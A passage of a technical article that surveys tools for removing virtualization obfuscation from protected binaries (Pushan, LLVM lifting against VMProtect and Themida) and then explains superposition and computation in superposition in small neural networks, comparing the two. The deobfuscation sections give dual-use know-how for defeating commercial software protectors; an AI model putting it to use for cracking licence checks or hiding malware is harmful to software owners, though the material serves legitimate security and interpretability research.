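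For comparison, Sudhir and colleagues scored the graphs that Yadegari and colleagues had released for some of the same programs, and these reached only 18 to 53 per cent. The earlier paper reported averages above 80 per cent, and the gap comes at least partly from the measure it used. Sudhir and colleagues found that this older measure could report a difference between two identical graphs. On 491 test pairs, it gave the exact distance for 36, while their own measure did so for 389.

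The larger test used 1,000 hash functions that Tigress had generated and virtualized in three ways. Pushan completed 988 of them, and 982 of the recovered graphs were identical to the originals. Salwan's tool finished only 647 within three days and recovered 68 identical graphs. Pushan recovered 643 identical graphs on those same 647 programs. Loops may explain part of this gap. Salwan's tool writes out each repetition of a loop, so its graph can differ from the original even if its code computes the right result.

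Sudhir and colleagues also ran each recovered program on 100 inputs. All the outputs were correct in 956 of the 1,000 cases. Recovery took four to eight hours per program on average, and ten hours for the Huffman program under Themida.

The decompiled code is complete but long. A typical Tigress program had under 190 lines originally, about 4,900 after obfuscation and about 700 after recovery. Sudhir and colleagues used a language model to shorten the recovered code when they analysed a VMProtect-protected file that had been on the malware-scanning site VirusTotal since 2018. Of 72 antivirus engines, 28 flagged the file as malicious. Pushan recovered its virtualized function in 85 minutes as 476 lines of code. Claude Opus 4.6 reduced these to about 30 lines and identified the function as a random number generator. With the shorter version, the researchers could extract a hidden script that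 patched the disk utility DiskGenius, probably to bypass its licence check. They concluded that the file was a software piracy tool, not malware in the usual sense.

### What Pushan takes for granted

Pushan has to find the virtual program counter. In VMProtect the counter moves between registers, so the tool checks at the start of each block for a register that points into random-looking data and advances steadily through it. In Themida and Tigress the counter stays in one place, and Pushan recognises it by the program's first read from an unusual region of the file. These rules worked on every sample from the three products. For five puzzles from hacking competitions, each with its own interpreter, the researchers located the counter by hand, and Pushan then recovered all five. In one of them, the solution appeared in the output as a series of comparisons with numbers such as 1885566054,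 whose four bytes spell "pctf".

Pushan also requires a program that is already unpacked, and each interpreter must have its own counter. The tests switched off VMProtect's and Themida's other protections, which a real attacker would probably leave on. The tests used VMProtect 3.5.0 because compliance reasons prevented the researchers from buying a newer version. Pushan doesn't simplify mixed Boolean-arithmetic, so it can recover a clean graph whose blocks are still unreadable. An analyst would have to pass those blocks to a tool such as MBA-Blast.

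### Letting a compiler remove the interpreter

When an interpreter runs a fixed program, many of its computations always give the same result, and compilers are good at removing such computations. An analyst can therefore translate the protected machine code into a compiler's intermediate language, a step called lifting, and let the optimiser do most of the deobfuscation. The security company Zimperium describes a tool, SATURN, that lifts obfuscated binaries into LLVM's intermediate language to simplify and recompile them. In 2021, secret club's *vmprotect llvm lifting 3* added seven optimisation steps to LLVM, some for problems specific to VMProtect, and presented six recovered functions.

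IDontCode and naci applied the approach to Themida in May 2026, without running the protected program. Their engine starts with every register and flag unknown except the stack pointer, which they set to a definite number so that the engine can match what the program writes to the stack with what it later reads back. The engine lifts one instruction after another until the next destination is unknown, then optimises the lifted code. If this leaves a single destination, as it does for an ordinary dispatch, the engine continues from there. Otherwise, either the code needs more optimisation or the program really branches at this point.

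IDontCode and naci rely mostly on general optimisations, and need to know how Themida operates only to handle branches and function calls in the bytecode. They say minor changes would adapt the technique to almost any virtualizer, including VMProtect. Their engine also turns the optimised code back into machine code and inserts it into the file, and they describe the result as nearly one-to-one with the original. Back Engineering Labs, which develops the engine, has partially deobfuscated Themida-protected files used by ring-1.io, including an implant that loads before the operating system.

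*Using LLVM to Deobfuscate and Devirtualize*, a set of slides about the lifter Mergen, lists loops without a fixed limit and complex mixed Boolean-arithmetic as the main difficulties in lifting. secret club (2026) reports that many people also give up on lifters because the existing tools are too hard to compile, and its author spent about a month redoing the build system of one of them, Remill.

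Other new tools still recover only part of the program. In May, *A Core-Structure-Based Automated Analysis Tool for Commercial Virtualization Obfuscation Deobfuscation* (2026) introduced VMPredator, which extracts what virtualized code computes. For small programs, its output was equivalent to the original. It works well on threaded interpreters but does not yet recover conditional branches, so it could recover the arithmetic of the hash program but not the choice between the two messages.

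### How protectors can respond

Each of these methods relies on a property of the interpreter that a protector can change. Salwan and colleagues suggest mixing input values into the decoder and dispatcher. Taint analysis would then mark the interpreter as part of the program, and if the virtual program counter became an unknown, the number of paths would explode. An obfuscator could also add misleading paths so that Pushan treats real constants as unknown. The recovered graph might then lack some branches or contain false ones. Sudhir and colleagues think they could counter this by tracking which path each value came from, but this would further slow an already slow tool.

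Protectors can also obfuscate the program before they virtualize it. An analyst who removes the interpreter then finds mixed Boolean-arithmetic or flattened code and needs other tools to deobfuscate it.

New virtualizers continue to appear. *XuanJia*, published in January 2026, presents one for protecting binaries and cites the attacks by Rolles and by Salwan and colleagues.

The simplest defence is to virtualize the interpreter itself. This doesn't stop Salwan's method in principle, but the trace grows with every layer. A Tigress challenge with two layers produced a trace of 140 million instructions, which the tool reduced to 320 in about two hours. Three layers were too much for the researchers' laptop, so they rented a larger machine. Each layer also slows the protected program. The hash function MD5 ran about 10 times slower with one layer, 100 times slower with two and 6,800 times slower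 with three.

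## A toy network that stores five features in two dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied superposition in networks so small that they could plot every weight. Earlier researchers had speculated that a layer might hold more features than it has dimensions. Researchers in compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, had long studied how to recover a list of mostly zero values from a few measurements. Elhage and colleagues could show superposition directly because they had invented the features and knew what every direction stood for.

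The network's only task is to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow layer. The input x is a list of n feature strengths. Each one is 0 with a fixed probability, the sparsity, and is otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Most features are inactive because most properties are rare: few words in a text refer to Martin Luther King, for example. The network turns x into an activation h of only m numbers and then tries to recover x from it:

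h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights in which each column is one feature's direction. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying h by Wᵀ gives the strength of h along each direction, as in the earlier example with "plural". The network then adds a constant, the bias b, to each strength, and the function ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative results with zero.

Training adjusts W and b to minimise the loss

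L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

averaged over many inputs. The importance Iᵢ sets how much an error in feature i costs. In a network that tells dog breeds apart, an error about floppy ears might cost more than most others.

The five features differed in importance, and the number that the network stored in its two dimensions depended on their sparsity. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and ignored the other three. When each feature was inactive 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

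### Reading the pentagon

Number the corners 1 to 5 in order, and give every direction length 1. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.309, the cosine of that angle. Directions two corners apart overlap by −0.809. A bias of −0.309 therefore cancels exactly the interference that one feature at full strength causes in its neighbours. The network then gives these outputs:

| Active features (strength 1) | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Outputs 4 and 5 |
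|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, its reading is 1 − 0.309 = 0.691. Its two neighbours read 0.309 − 0.309 = 0, and the other two readings are negative, so ReLU sets them to 0. The network recovers the right feature at reduced strength, but it would miss any feature with a strength below 0.309.

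Features 1 and 2 are neighbours, so each adds 0.309 to the other's reading. This cancels the bias of −0.309, and the network outputs 1 + 0.309 − 0.309 = 1 for both.

When features 1 and 3 are both present, each lowers the other's reading by 0.809 because they aren't neighbours. Both end at 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118, which ReLU turns into 0. Feature 2 lies between them and gains 0.309 from each, so the network outputs 0.309 + 0.309 − 0.309 = 0.309 for it although it is absent.

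A better way of reading h would not fix this error. The directions of features 1 and 3 add up to 0.618 times the direction of feature 2. Features 1 and 3 at full strength therefore produce the same activation, (0.191, 0.588), as feature 2 alone at strength 0.618, so h contains no information that could tell the two inputs apart.

Such errors are rare when the features are sparse. If each feature is active 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, 92 per cent of inputs have at most one active feature. Trained pentagons also undo the weakening by making the directions longer than 1. For example, with directions about 1.2 long and a bias of −0.447, a single feature of strength 1 comes back as exactly 1. But two neighbours active together at strength 1 then come back too strong, at 1.447 each, and the false feature between two active non-neighbours rises to 0.447.

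### When sharing a dimension pays

A network without ReLU never gains from superposition. Elhage and colleagues explain that its loss has two parts, a benefit for each feature it represents and a penalty for every overlap, and the penalty always outweighs the benefit once the dimensions run out. ReLU reduces the penalty because it sets negative outputs to zero. Two features with opposite directions then don't interfere with each other, as long as only one is active.

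The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1 and is active with probability p, the first has importance 1 and the second has importance I. There are three sensible choices of weights:

| Weights | What happens to the second feature | Expected loss | Loss if I = 0.5, p = 0.05 | Loss if I = 0.5, p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | The network drops it | I·p(1 − p) | 0.024 | 0.12 |
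| (0, 1) | It has the dimension to itself | p(1 − p) | 0.048 | 0.24 |
| (1, −1) | It shares the dimension | (1 + I)p² | 0.004 | 0.24 |

With the weights (1, −1), the activation is 1 if only the first feature is active and −1 if only the second is. If both are active, they cancel to 0 and the network outputs neither. This happens with probability p², whereas dropping a feature causes errors at a rate close to p, so storing both features in one dimension causes fewer errors when p is small.

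If the second feature is the less important one, sharing a dimension is worthwhile when p, the probability that a feature is active, is below I/(1 + 2I), where I is the second feature's importance relative to the first. This threshold is one third for equally important features. For features active 5 per cent of the time, sharing is worthwhile even if one is up to 18 times as important as the other, but at 25 per cent their importance must differ by less than a factor of two. Otherwise, the network gives the dimension to the more important feature and drops the other.

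Elhage and colleagues varied the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10, both in calculations and in trained networks. The boundaries between the three outcomes were sharp, so a small change in sparsity could move a feature from one outcome to another. The pentagon also changes abruptly when one of its features becomes about 2.5 times rarer than the others. Training then drops that feature and arranges the remaining four in opposite pairs.

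In a network with 20 features and five dimensions, the less important features began to share dimensions first, and the most important kept their own the longest. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features again formed regular shapes: opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. A feature has half a dimension in a pair and two fifths of a dimension in a pentagon.

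The arrangement also depends on how often features occur together. In the toy networks, features that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions, while features that always did tended to get perpendicular ones. But *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that overlap between correlated features can help. If "Christmas" and "December" point in similar directions, each makes the other easier to read, and the network doesn't have to filter out this interference. The overlap would be a drawback in an unusual phrase such as "Christmas in July".

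*Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) repeated the experiment with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average. In narrow layers, the features split into a group with clear directions and a group with almost none, even though nothing in the data distinguished them. The group with clear directions always contained more features than the layer had dimensions. Above a critical width, every feature had a direction and the loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to width. The critical width grows almost in proportion to the number of active features. If some features occur more often than others, training prioritizes the frequent ones and the critical width increases.

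### What theory guarantees about reading features back

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a September survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), shows that how wide a layer must be to avoid errors like the one with features 1 and 3 depends on how one reads the layer, which inputs one allows and how much error one accepts. Many results that seem to conflict differ only in these choices.

In the two-feature example with weights (1, −1), reading with ReLU recovers almost all the variation in both features when they are rare. The best linear reading, which only multiplies the activation by a number and adds a constant, recovers half of it, however rare the features are. A researcher who tests for a feature with a linear reading could therefore conclude that much of it is missing, even though the network can recover it well.

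For n features, of which at most k are active, the main results are as follows. The widths leave out constant factors.

| How one reads the layer | What the result guarantees | Sufficient width |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed linear reading | A small error for every combination of active features | k² log n |
| One fixed linear reading | A small error with high probability, for randomly chosen directions | k log n |
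| A search for the list of features with the smallest total strength that explains h | Exact recovery for every combination | k log(n/k) |

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, established the result in the first row and proved that no linear reading can do much better. Doubling the number of active features therefore requires almost four times the width. The required width grows only logarithmically with the number of available features, so a layer can still store exponentially many of them. Adding a bias and a function like ReLU doesn't reduce the required width much if the guarantee has to cover every combination of active features.

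The second row gives up that guarantee and is closer to what networks do, since they only have to work on the inputs they usually receive. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) gives a formula with explicit constants. For example, if a layer stores 10,000 features and ten are active, about 1,160 dimensions are enough to keep the error in every reading within 0.5 in 99 per cent of cases, if there is no other noise.

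The toy network's own formula, ReLU(Wᵀh + b), also has guarantees when features are either on or off and the network only has to identify which are on (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026, *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*). With evenly spread directions, it does this correctly for nearly all inputs with up to about m/log n active features. For it to work on every input, the number of active features has to stay below about √m.

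An example with colours shows what goes wrong when too many features are active at once. Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, stand for red, green and blue. A dark red with one third of full red then has the same activation as a salmon colour with full red and two thirds each of green and blue. If at most two of the three are ever active, every activation belongs to only one colour. The pentagon has five directions in the same plane, so even two active features can be ambiguous.

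All these results assume that the directions are known. In the toy network they are the columns of W, but in a trained language model researchers have to estimate them from activations. Shi and colleagues treat this estimation as a separate problem, because a set of directions can reproduce the activations well without being the directions the network uses.

### Polysemantic neurons

Superposition and polysemantic neurons often occur together, and researchers sometimes use the terms interchangeably. Researchers observe polysemantic neurons, and superposition is one explanation for them. If a layer stores more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature.

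A neuron can respond to several features even when none of them are in superposition. Suppose two features have the perpendicular directions (0.707, 0.707) and (−0.707, 0.707). With strengths 3 and 1, the activation is (1.41, 2.83), and both neurons respond to both features. Taking the dot product of the activation with each direction returns exactly 3 and 1. The features are not in superposition, because rotating the layer by 45 degrees would give each one its own neuron.

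Rotating the pentagon changes what each neuron responds to but not the network's outputs, so neuron responses can't show whether the features are in superposition. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the feature directions. They require that the directions overlap and that a single reading method recovers every feature to a stated accuracy.

Polysemantic neurons also appear in layers with enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and others in which random starting weights pushed several features towards the same neuron, and training never separated them. Labels for neurons can also mislead. Bolukbasi and others found that the inputs that most strongly activate a random direction form a coherent pattern about as often as those for a real neuron. Toy networks show that a shortage of dimensions can produce polysemantic neurons,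 but nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in large networks comes from that shortage.

If the features are perpendicular but don't line up with the neurons, an analyst can recover them exactly by finding the right rotation, but no rotation can separate features that are in superposition.

### Superposition as lossy compression

The toy network's researchers know how many features there are, which nobody does for a real one. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, propose a measure that works without this knowledge. They first train a sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Then they work out each direction's share pᵢ of the total activation and combine the shares into an effective number of features:

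F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

H is the entropy, a standard measure of how evenly the shares are spread. Dividing F by the number of neurons N gives the degree of superposition, ψ. For five equally used features in two neurons, F is 5 and ψ is 2.5. If one feature takes 60 per cent of the activation and the other four take 10 per cent each, F falls to 3.4 and ψ to 1.7. Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the number of neurons the layer would need to carry the same features without interference, so ψ above 1 means that the layer compresses its features with some loss.

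The researchers tested the measure on 100 toy networks, where it correlated closely (0.94) with the degree of superposition calculated from the weights. It found no superposition in networks that reverse or sort short sequences. Their scores stayed at or below 1 however much the researchers narrowed them, and eventually the networks stopped working. This is probably because such tasks use most of their features on every input, so features that shared dimensions would cause constant errors.

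Another test distinguished superposition from polysemantic neurons. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, is known to spread each feature over several neurons. Bereska and colleagues found that it cut the effective number of features by up to half. They suggest that the redundant copies take up room other features could have used.

The paper shows that interference offers a way to build adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network fail. In the pentagon, feature 1 at full strength gives a reading of 0.691. Adding 0.2 to each of features 3 and 4 lowers that reading to 0.367, although feature 1 hasn't changed. If every feature had its own dimension, changing other features would not affect the reading.

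Elhage and colleagues found that their networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples when superposition formed. Training on adversarial examples reduced superposition, but eliminated it only when the alterations to the inputs were very large. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) found the same reduction in toy networks. In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), all 1,000 attacks failed on a network that had as many dimensions as features. These results suggested that a network can become robust only by losing superposition.

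Bereska and colleagues tested this on image classifiers and found that adversarial training can increase or decrease superposition. The effective number of features as much as doubled when there were two classes, but fell by up to 60 per cent when there were ten. Narrow networks lost features and wide ones gained them. In ResNet-18, a standard image network, the early layers lost up to half of their features, while the number in the deep layers grew up to fourfold. They call the gains abundance, where a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, and the losses scarcity, where a network without spare capacity has to drop some.

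*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) explains that adversarial training reduces superposition by making the network drop features that an attacker can easily manipulate, which leaves fewer to store. The dropped features suffer more interference on average than the ones the network keeps, which tend to form opposite pairs. This explains the scarcity case but not the abundance case.

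Measurement may explain part of the conflict. Bereska and colleagues' count depends on the quality of the sparse autoencoder, which can split one feature into several, and they recommend using it only to compare networks. The number of features may also matter less than how they are arranged. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* reports that adversarially trained toy networks were often more robust than their degree of superposition would predict. A network could therefore store more features and still be harder to attack if their overlaps did less harm.

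### Superposition and obfuscation, property by property

| Property | Obfuscated program | Layer in superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Same output as the original | Errors when overlapping features are active together |
| Cause | A protector's decision | Training for a low loss in a narrow layer |
| Effect on size | Larger and slower | Narrower than a layer without sharing |
| Key | Random choices for each file, which the protector could record | Directions that nobody chose or recorded |
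| Response to analysts | Protectors adapt to new tools | None |

Accuracy is the most important difference for someone trying to undo the effect. Suppose an analyst replaces the pentagon with five neurons, one per feature. The new network is easy to read, but when features 1 and 3 are active, it outputs 1 and 3, while the pentagon outputs 2. So by Collberg and colleagues' definition, neither is an obfuscated version of the other. An analyst who wants to predict the original network's behaviour has to keep the interference, because it causes the false output of feature 2.

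The developer of a software protector would treat such an error as a bug. But a rare error adds only a little to a network's training loss, so training favors storing the extra feature if that lowers the loss by more than the error raises it.

Elhage and colleagues suggest that trained networks noisily simulate larger networks in which every feature has its own neuron. The larger network would correspond to the program P, and the trained one to P′. But nobody built the larger network, so an analyst has no original to compare a reconstruction with.

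Superposition arises because a layer saves space by storing many features in few dimensions, which also makes the network hard to analyze. Flattening and virtualization instead add code to make a program hard to analyze.

Superposition resembles the work of an optimising compiler more than that of an obfuscator. To make a program faster, the compiler keeps several variables in the same register if the program never needs them at the same time, which also makes the machine code harder to follow. Features that rarely occur together share a network's dimensions in much the same way. But the compiler checks that variables never collide, whereas the network relies only on collisions being rare. People also scramble networks deliberately, for example to protect users' privacy when a model runs on someone else's servers. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation*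 (2025), which studies this practice, remarks that superposition, too, "scrambles human legibility".

The third difference is that a trained network has no key. A virtualizer invents a new bytecode language for each file, and anyone with the list of codes can read the program at once. Training can also store the same features in different directions each time, since a rotated pentagon works equally well, but it produces no list of those directions for a developer to keep or share. The company that trained a network starts with the same weights as any outsider who has a copy, although it knows more about the training data. The weights contain everything the network uses, so an analyst has to write a description that doesn't exist yet rather than recover a secret.

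Protectors design their methods to defeat analysts, as with Code Virtualizer's fake dispatch loop. The toy network's loss contains no term for an analyst's effort, so training does not favour confusing arrangements. It produced pentagons and tetrahedra, which are easy to recognise once someone plots them. A protector would avoid such regularity, because it helps analysts, as it helped David and colleagues with X-Tunnel. Larger networks may be less regular, and Elhage and colleagues suspect that the shapes are at least partly a peculiarity of their toy model.

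## A small network that computes in superposition

The pentagon network stores five features and returns them unchanged. Layers in larger networks also combine features into new ones, for example "French" and "plural" into "French plural". A network computes in superposition if one of its layers computes more of these combinations than the layer has neurons.

Stored features are easier to recover than calculations. A stored activation is a sum of directions, which dot products can separate with some interference. A calculation passes the sum through a function such as ReLU, after which the contributions no longer separate. Suppose x, y, u and v are each 0 or 1. A neuron that computes ReLU(x + y − 1) outputs 1 only if x and y are both 1, so it computes x AND y. If the same neuron also has to compute u AND v, it becomes ReLU(x + y + u + v − 1), which also outputs 1 when only x and u are 1.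 An analyst has to work out which combinations the neuron is meant to detect and which activate it by accident, and can't tell from the neuron's output alone.

Computing with features also requires cleaner inputs than reading them does. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) give an example where a threshold on a linear reading identifies each of two features without error, but no layer of neurons can compute their AND in a form that can be read the same way. In this example, activations with and without a feature can be arbitrarily close together, and a layer can amplify a small difference only by a limited factor. The paper therefore requires every reading to be within a fixed error of 0 or 1.

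### Computing every pair with shared neurons

Hänni and colleagues study a network with m inputs, each on or off, that has to compute the AND of every pair. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 inputs would need 499,500 neurons. If only a few inputs are on at a time, far fewer will do:

1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs, with weight 1 and bias −1. The neuron then outputs 0 unless at least two of its inputs are on.
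2. To read x AND y, average the outputs of all the neurons that connect to both x and y.

Suppose there are 10,000 neurons and each connects to any given input with a probability of one in ten. About 100 neurons then connect to both x and y. On average, they respond as follows, where z and w are any other inputs:

| Inputs that are on | Output of the 100 neurons | Average |
|---|---|---|
| x and y | All output 1 | 1 |
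| x, y and z | 90 output 1, 10 output 2 | 1.1 |
| x and z | 10 output 1, 90 output 0 | 0.1 |
| z and w | 1 outputs 1, 99 output 0 | 0.01 |

Any single neuron can be badly wrong, but the average over the 100 neurons stays close to the right answer. These neurons share few inputs besides x and y, so z disturbs only the ten that connect to it. With more neurons, each can connect to fewer inputs, which reduces the error, and every pair of inputs still shares enough neurons to average over.

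For a fixed error and a fixed number of active inputs, the number of neurons grows only as a power of log m if each input arrives separately, but faster if the inputs are themselves in superposition. For inputs in superposition, Hänni and colleagues' abstract gives about m^(2/3) neurons, while their theorem for a single layer gives about √m. They also need m^(2/3) for deep networks, where each layer's errors feed into the next. In these networks, they place a correcting layer after every computing layer to push the readings back towards 0 and 1.

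A million inputs have about 500 billion pairs, and m^(2/3) is only 10,000. But these expressions leave out powers of log m, which are large at any practical size. Shi and colleagues point out that the bound for separate inputs contains log⁸ m, which is about 25 billion for a million inputs. The construction shows how the required network size grows, but not that a network of ordinary size could use it.

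Hänni and colleagues also proved that a linear readout can recover every pairwise AND from a wide enough layer, even one with random weights. Being able to read "French and plural" from a network's activations therefore does not show that the network uses this combination.

### How many functions fit

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a limit on such sharing by counting the tasks that one architecture must be able to perform. Suppose a network has to be able to compute any list of 10,000 ANDs over 1,000 inputs, and only its parameters determine which list it computes. Each list then needs different parameters. There are about 2^189,000 possible lists, so almost all of them need at least 189,000 bits of parameters. At eight bits each, that is about 23,600 parameters, or one square weight matrix for 154 neurons.

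In general, computing m′ functions takes at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons, even if the network is allowed to be wrong on some inputs. A layer of n neurons can therefore compute at most about n²/log n functions, although it can store exponentially many features. For 1,000 neurons, the limit is on the order of a hundred thousand functions, so an analyst would have to find at most about that many in that layer.

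Adler and Shavit came close to this limit with a construction that needs about √m′ log m′ neurons and makes no errors when at most two inputs are on. The number of neurons needed grows exponentially with the number of active inputs. For inputs that appear in few ANDs, Adler and Shavit give each output its own random set of neurons, called an output channel, and connect both of its inputs to that set. Hänni and colleagues instead give each input a random set of neurons and use it for every pair that includes that input.

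Adler and Shavit's lower bound is consistent with Hänni and colleagues' smaller neuron count for separate inputs. Hänni and colleagues always compute the same complete list of pairs, and they count the neurons but not the weights that read the results off them. Those weights can hold much of the information that the bound counts.

### Fifty neurons and a hundred functions

Neither construction shows that training would find such a solution. In 2025, Dan Braun and others trained a small network that seemed to find one. Its input was a list of 100 numbers, most of them 0 and the rest between −1 and 1. A fixed random table gave each number its own direction in a space of 1,000 dimensions. The network had one layer of 50 ReLU neurons and a residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. For each number x, the network had to return x + ReLU(x). The residual connection supplied x,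 so the 50 neurons only had to compute the 100 ReLU functions.

The obvious solution assigns one function to each of the 50 neurons and ignores the other 50 functions. An ignored function has an average squared error of 1/6 when its input is active, so the average over all 100 functions is 1/12, or about 0.083. Braun's network had a lower error on sparse inputs and spread each function over several neurons, so the researchers concluded that it computed more functions than it had neurons.

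Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the residual connection. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03. The value of x that came back through the residual connection therefore contained traces of the other 99 inputs, and the neurons could lower the loss by cancelling them. Bhagat and colleagues showed that the task is equivalent to training the 50 neurons alone, without the residual connection, on the target

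ReLU(x) + Mx,

where M is a table of the small amounts that have to be cancelled. They then varied M and found that:

- With M set to zero, the network no longer beat the obvious solution on sparse inputs.
- A network trained with M fell back to the loss of the obvious solution as soon as they continued its training without M.
- The advantage grew with the size of the entries in M, up to about 0.03, and then shrank.
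- The directions that the neurons read and wrote lay mostly in the 50 dimensions where M was strongest.

Bhagat and colleagues also built weights by hand from M alone. These beat the obvious solution too, but they did not match the trained network, so the exact mechanism is still unknown. Shi and colleagues note that the published curves come from single training runs. Still, a network that really computed 100 functions with 50 neurons should have kept its advantage without M.

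### Raising the error to the fourth power

Without the residual connection, any large improvement over the obvious solution must come from sharing neurons. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested such a network in July 2026, in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. Heimersheim also worked on the two earlier papers. The network has 100 inputs, 50 ReLU neurons without biases and 100 outputs. Each input is active 2 per cent of the time, so two are active on average, and each output should be the ReLU of the corresponding input.

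With the usual squared error, training again produced the obvious solution. The researchers then trained the network on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily. Suppose a network can either compute 50 functions perfectly and miss the other 50 by 1, or miss all 100 by 0.75. The squared errors total 50 for the first option and about 56 for the second, which favours dropping half of the functions, but the fourth powers total 50 and about 32, which favours sharing.

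The fourth-power network computed all 100 functions about equally well. Its fourth-power loss was 28 times lower than that of the obvious solution. The standard deviation of the errors across functions, divided by their mean, was 0.999 with squared error, where half the functions had no error and half had a large one. It was between 0.028 and 0.046 with exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8. Ten training runs with different starting weights gave nearly the same values.

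They then worked out how the network does it. The weights from the inputs to the neurons fall into two groups, large positive ones around 0.34 and small negative ones around −0.02. Each input has large weights to five to seven neurons, which the researchers call its codeword, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. If an input is 0.5, its codeword neurons receive about 0.17 each, and the others receive −0.01, which ReLU turns into 0. The output weights then recover the input from its codeword. They are very close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, the matrix that comes nearest to undoing them.

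Codewords overlap, so an active input also produces a little output for other functions that share its neurons. The network limits this interference by shrinking all its outputs to about 0.81 of their correct values.

To check the explanation, the researchers moved the activations that one input produced on its codeword onto another input's codeword. In every pair they tested, the strongest output was then the one belonging to the second input. They also rebuilt the network from its codewords and three numbers, which set the large weights, the small weights and the output scale. The rebuilt network's loss was only 1.13 times that of the trained network. Codewords designed by hand, with five neurons each and as little overlap as possible, did about as well, at 1.12 times.

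The three numbers don't capture how the large weights vary from neuron to neuron, and the network needs this variation to reach its best loss. Neurons that belong to more codewords have smaller weights, which accounts for about two thirds of the variation. The researchers could check their account against 100 functions they had chosen themselves, which nobody can do with a language model.

### Does training usually find sparse codes?

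The codewords resemble Hänni and colleagues' random subsets. The choice of loss seems to matter beyond this one network. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) trained 400 small networks with up to 400 neurons and measured the interference left by the best linear readout. It was 19 to 32 times the theoretical minimum in networks trained on the squared error, and within 0.02 per cent of the minimum in those trained on the fourth power. They warn against taking the second result as a sign of clever design, because random directions also come within 0.05 per cent of the minimum. The fourth-power networks tolerated more active features than random directions, but this advantage shrank from 42 to 18 per cent as the networks grew.

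Networks trained on other tasks can learn different solutions. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network with 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons to compute all 4,950 pairwise ANDs, with three inputs on at a time. The loss was based on squared errors, with extra weight on the rare cases where one or both inputs of a pair were on. The network learned a circuit in which every neuron contributes to every output. Each weight takes one of two values, typically about 0.1 and −0.25, in no recognisable pattern.

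For any pair x and y, this divides the neurons into four classes. With a bias of 0.05 and no other inputs on, their outputs are:

| x | y | Both weights 0.1 | x 0.1, y −0.25 | x −0.25, y 0.1 | Both weights −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the first and last classes, subtracting the middle two and multiplying by 4 gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is x AND y. Other inputs add noise, which the output weights reduce by averaging over many neurons. Newgas estimates that this circuit has a lower error than the sparse construction when few inputs are on. The circuit stops forming when about ten of the 100 inputs are on at once, particularly in narrow layers. Training spread each AND over the whole layer even when there was one neuron available for every pair.

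An analyst can tell which neurons serve which function directly from the large weights in the trained fourth-power network. In Newgas's trained network, every weight matters, and only the output weights show which function a group of neurons computes.

### Reading codes from the signs of the weights

Some researchers try to recover a network's calculations from its weights alone, much as static analysis examines a program without running it. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) look only at whether each weight is positive, negative or close to zero. They expect a trained network to use something like Adler and Shavit's output channels, in which inputs that belong together have large weights to the same neurons, and they call this feature channel coding.

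Suppose a layer with six neurons has the following weights, where + stands for 1, and a bias of −1:

| Neuron | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ | x₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | 0 | + | + | 0 | + |
| 2 | + | 0 | 0 | + | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | + | + | 0 | + | + | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | + | 0 | 0 | + | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | + | + | 0 | + | + |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | + | 0 | 0 | + |

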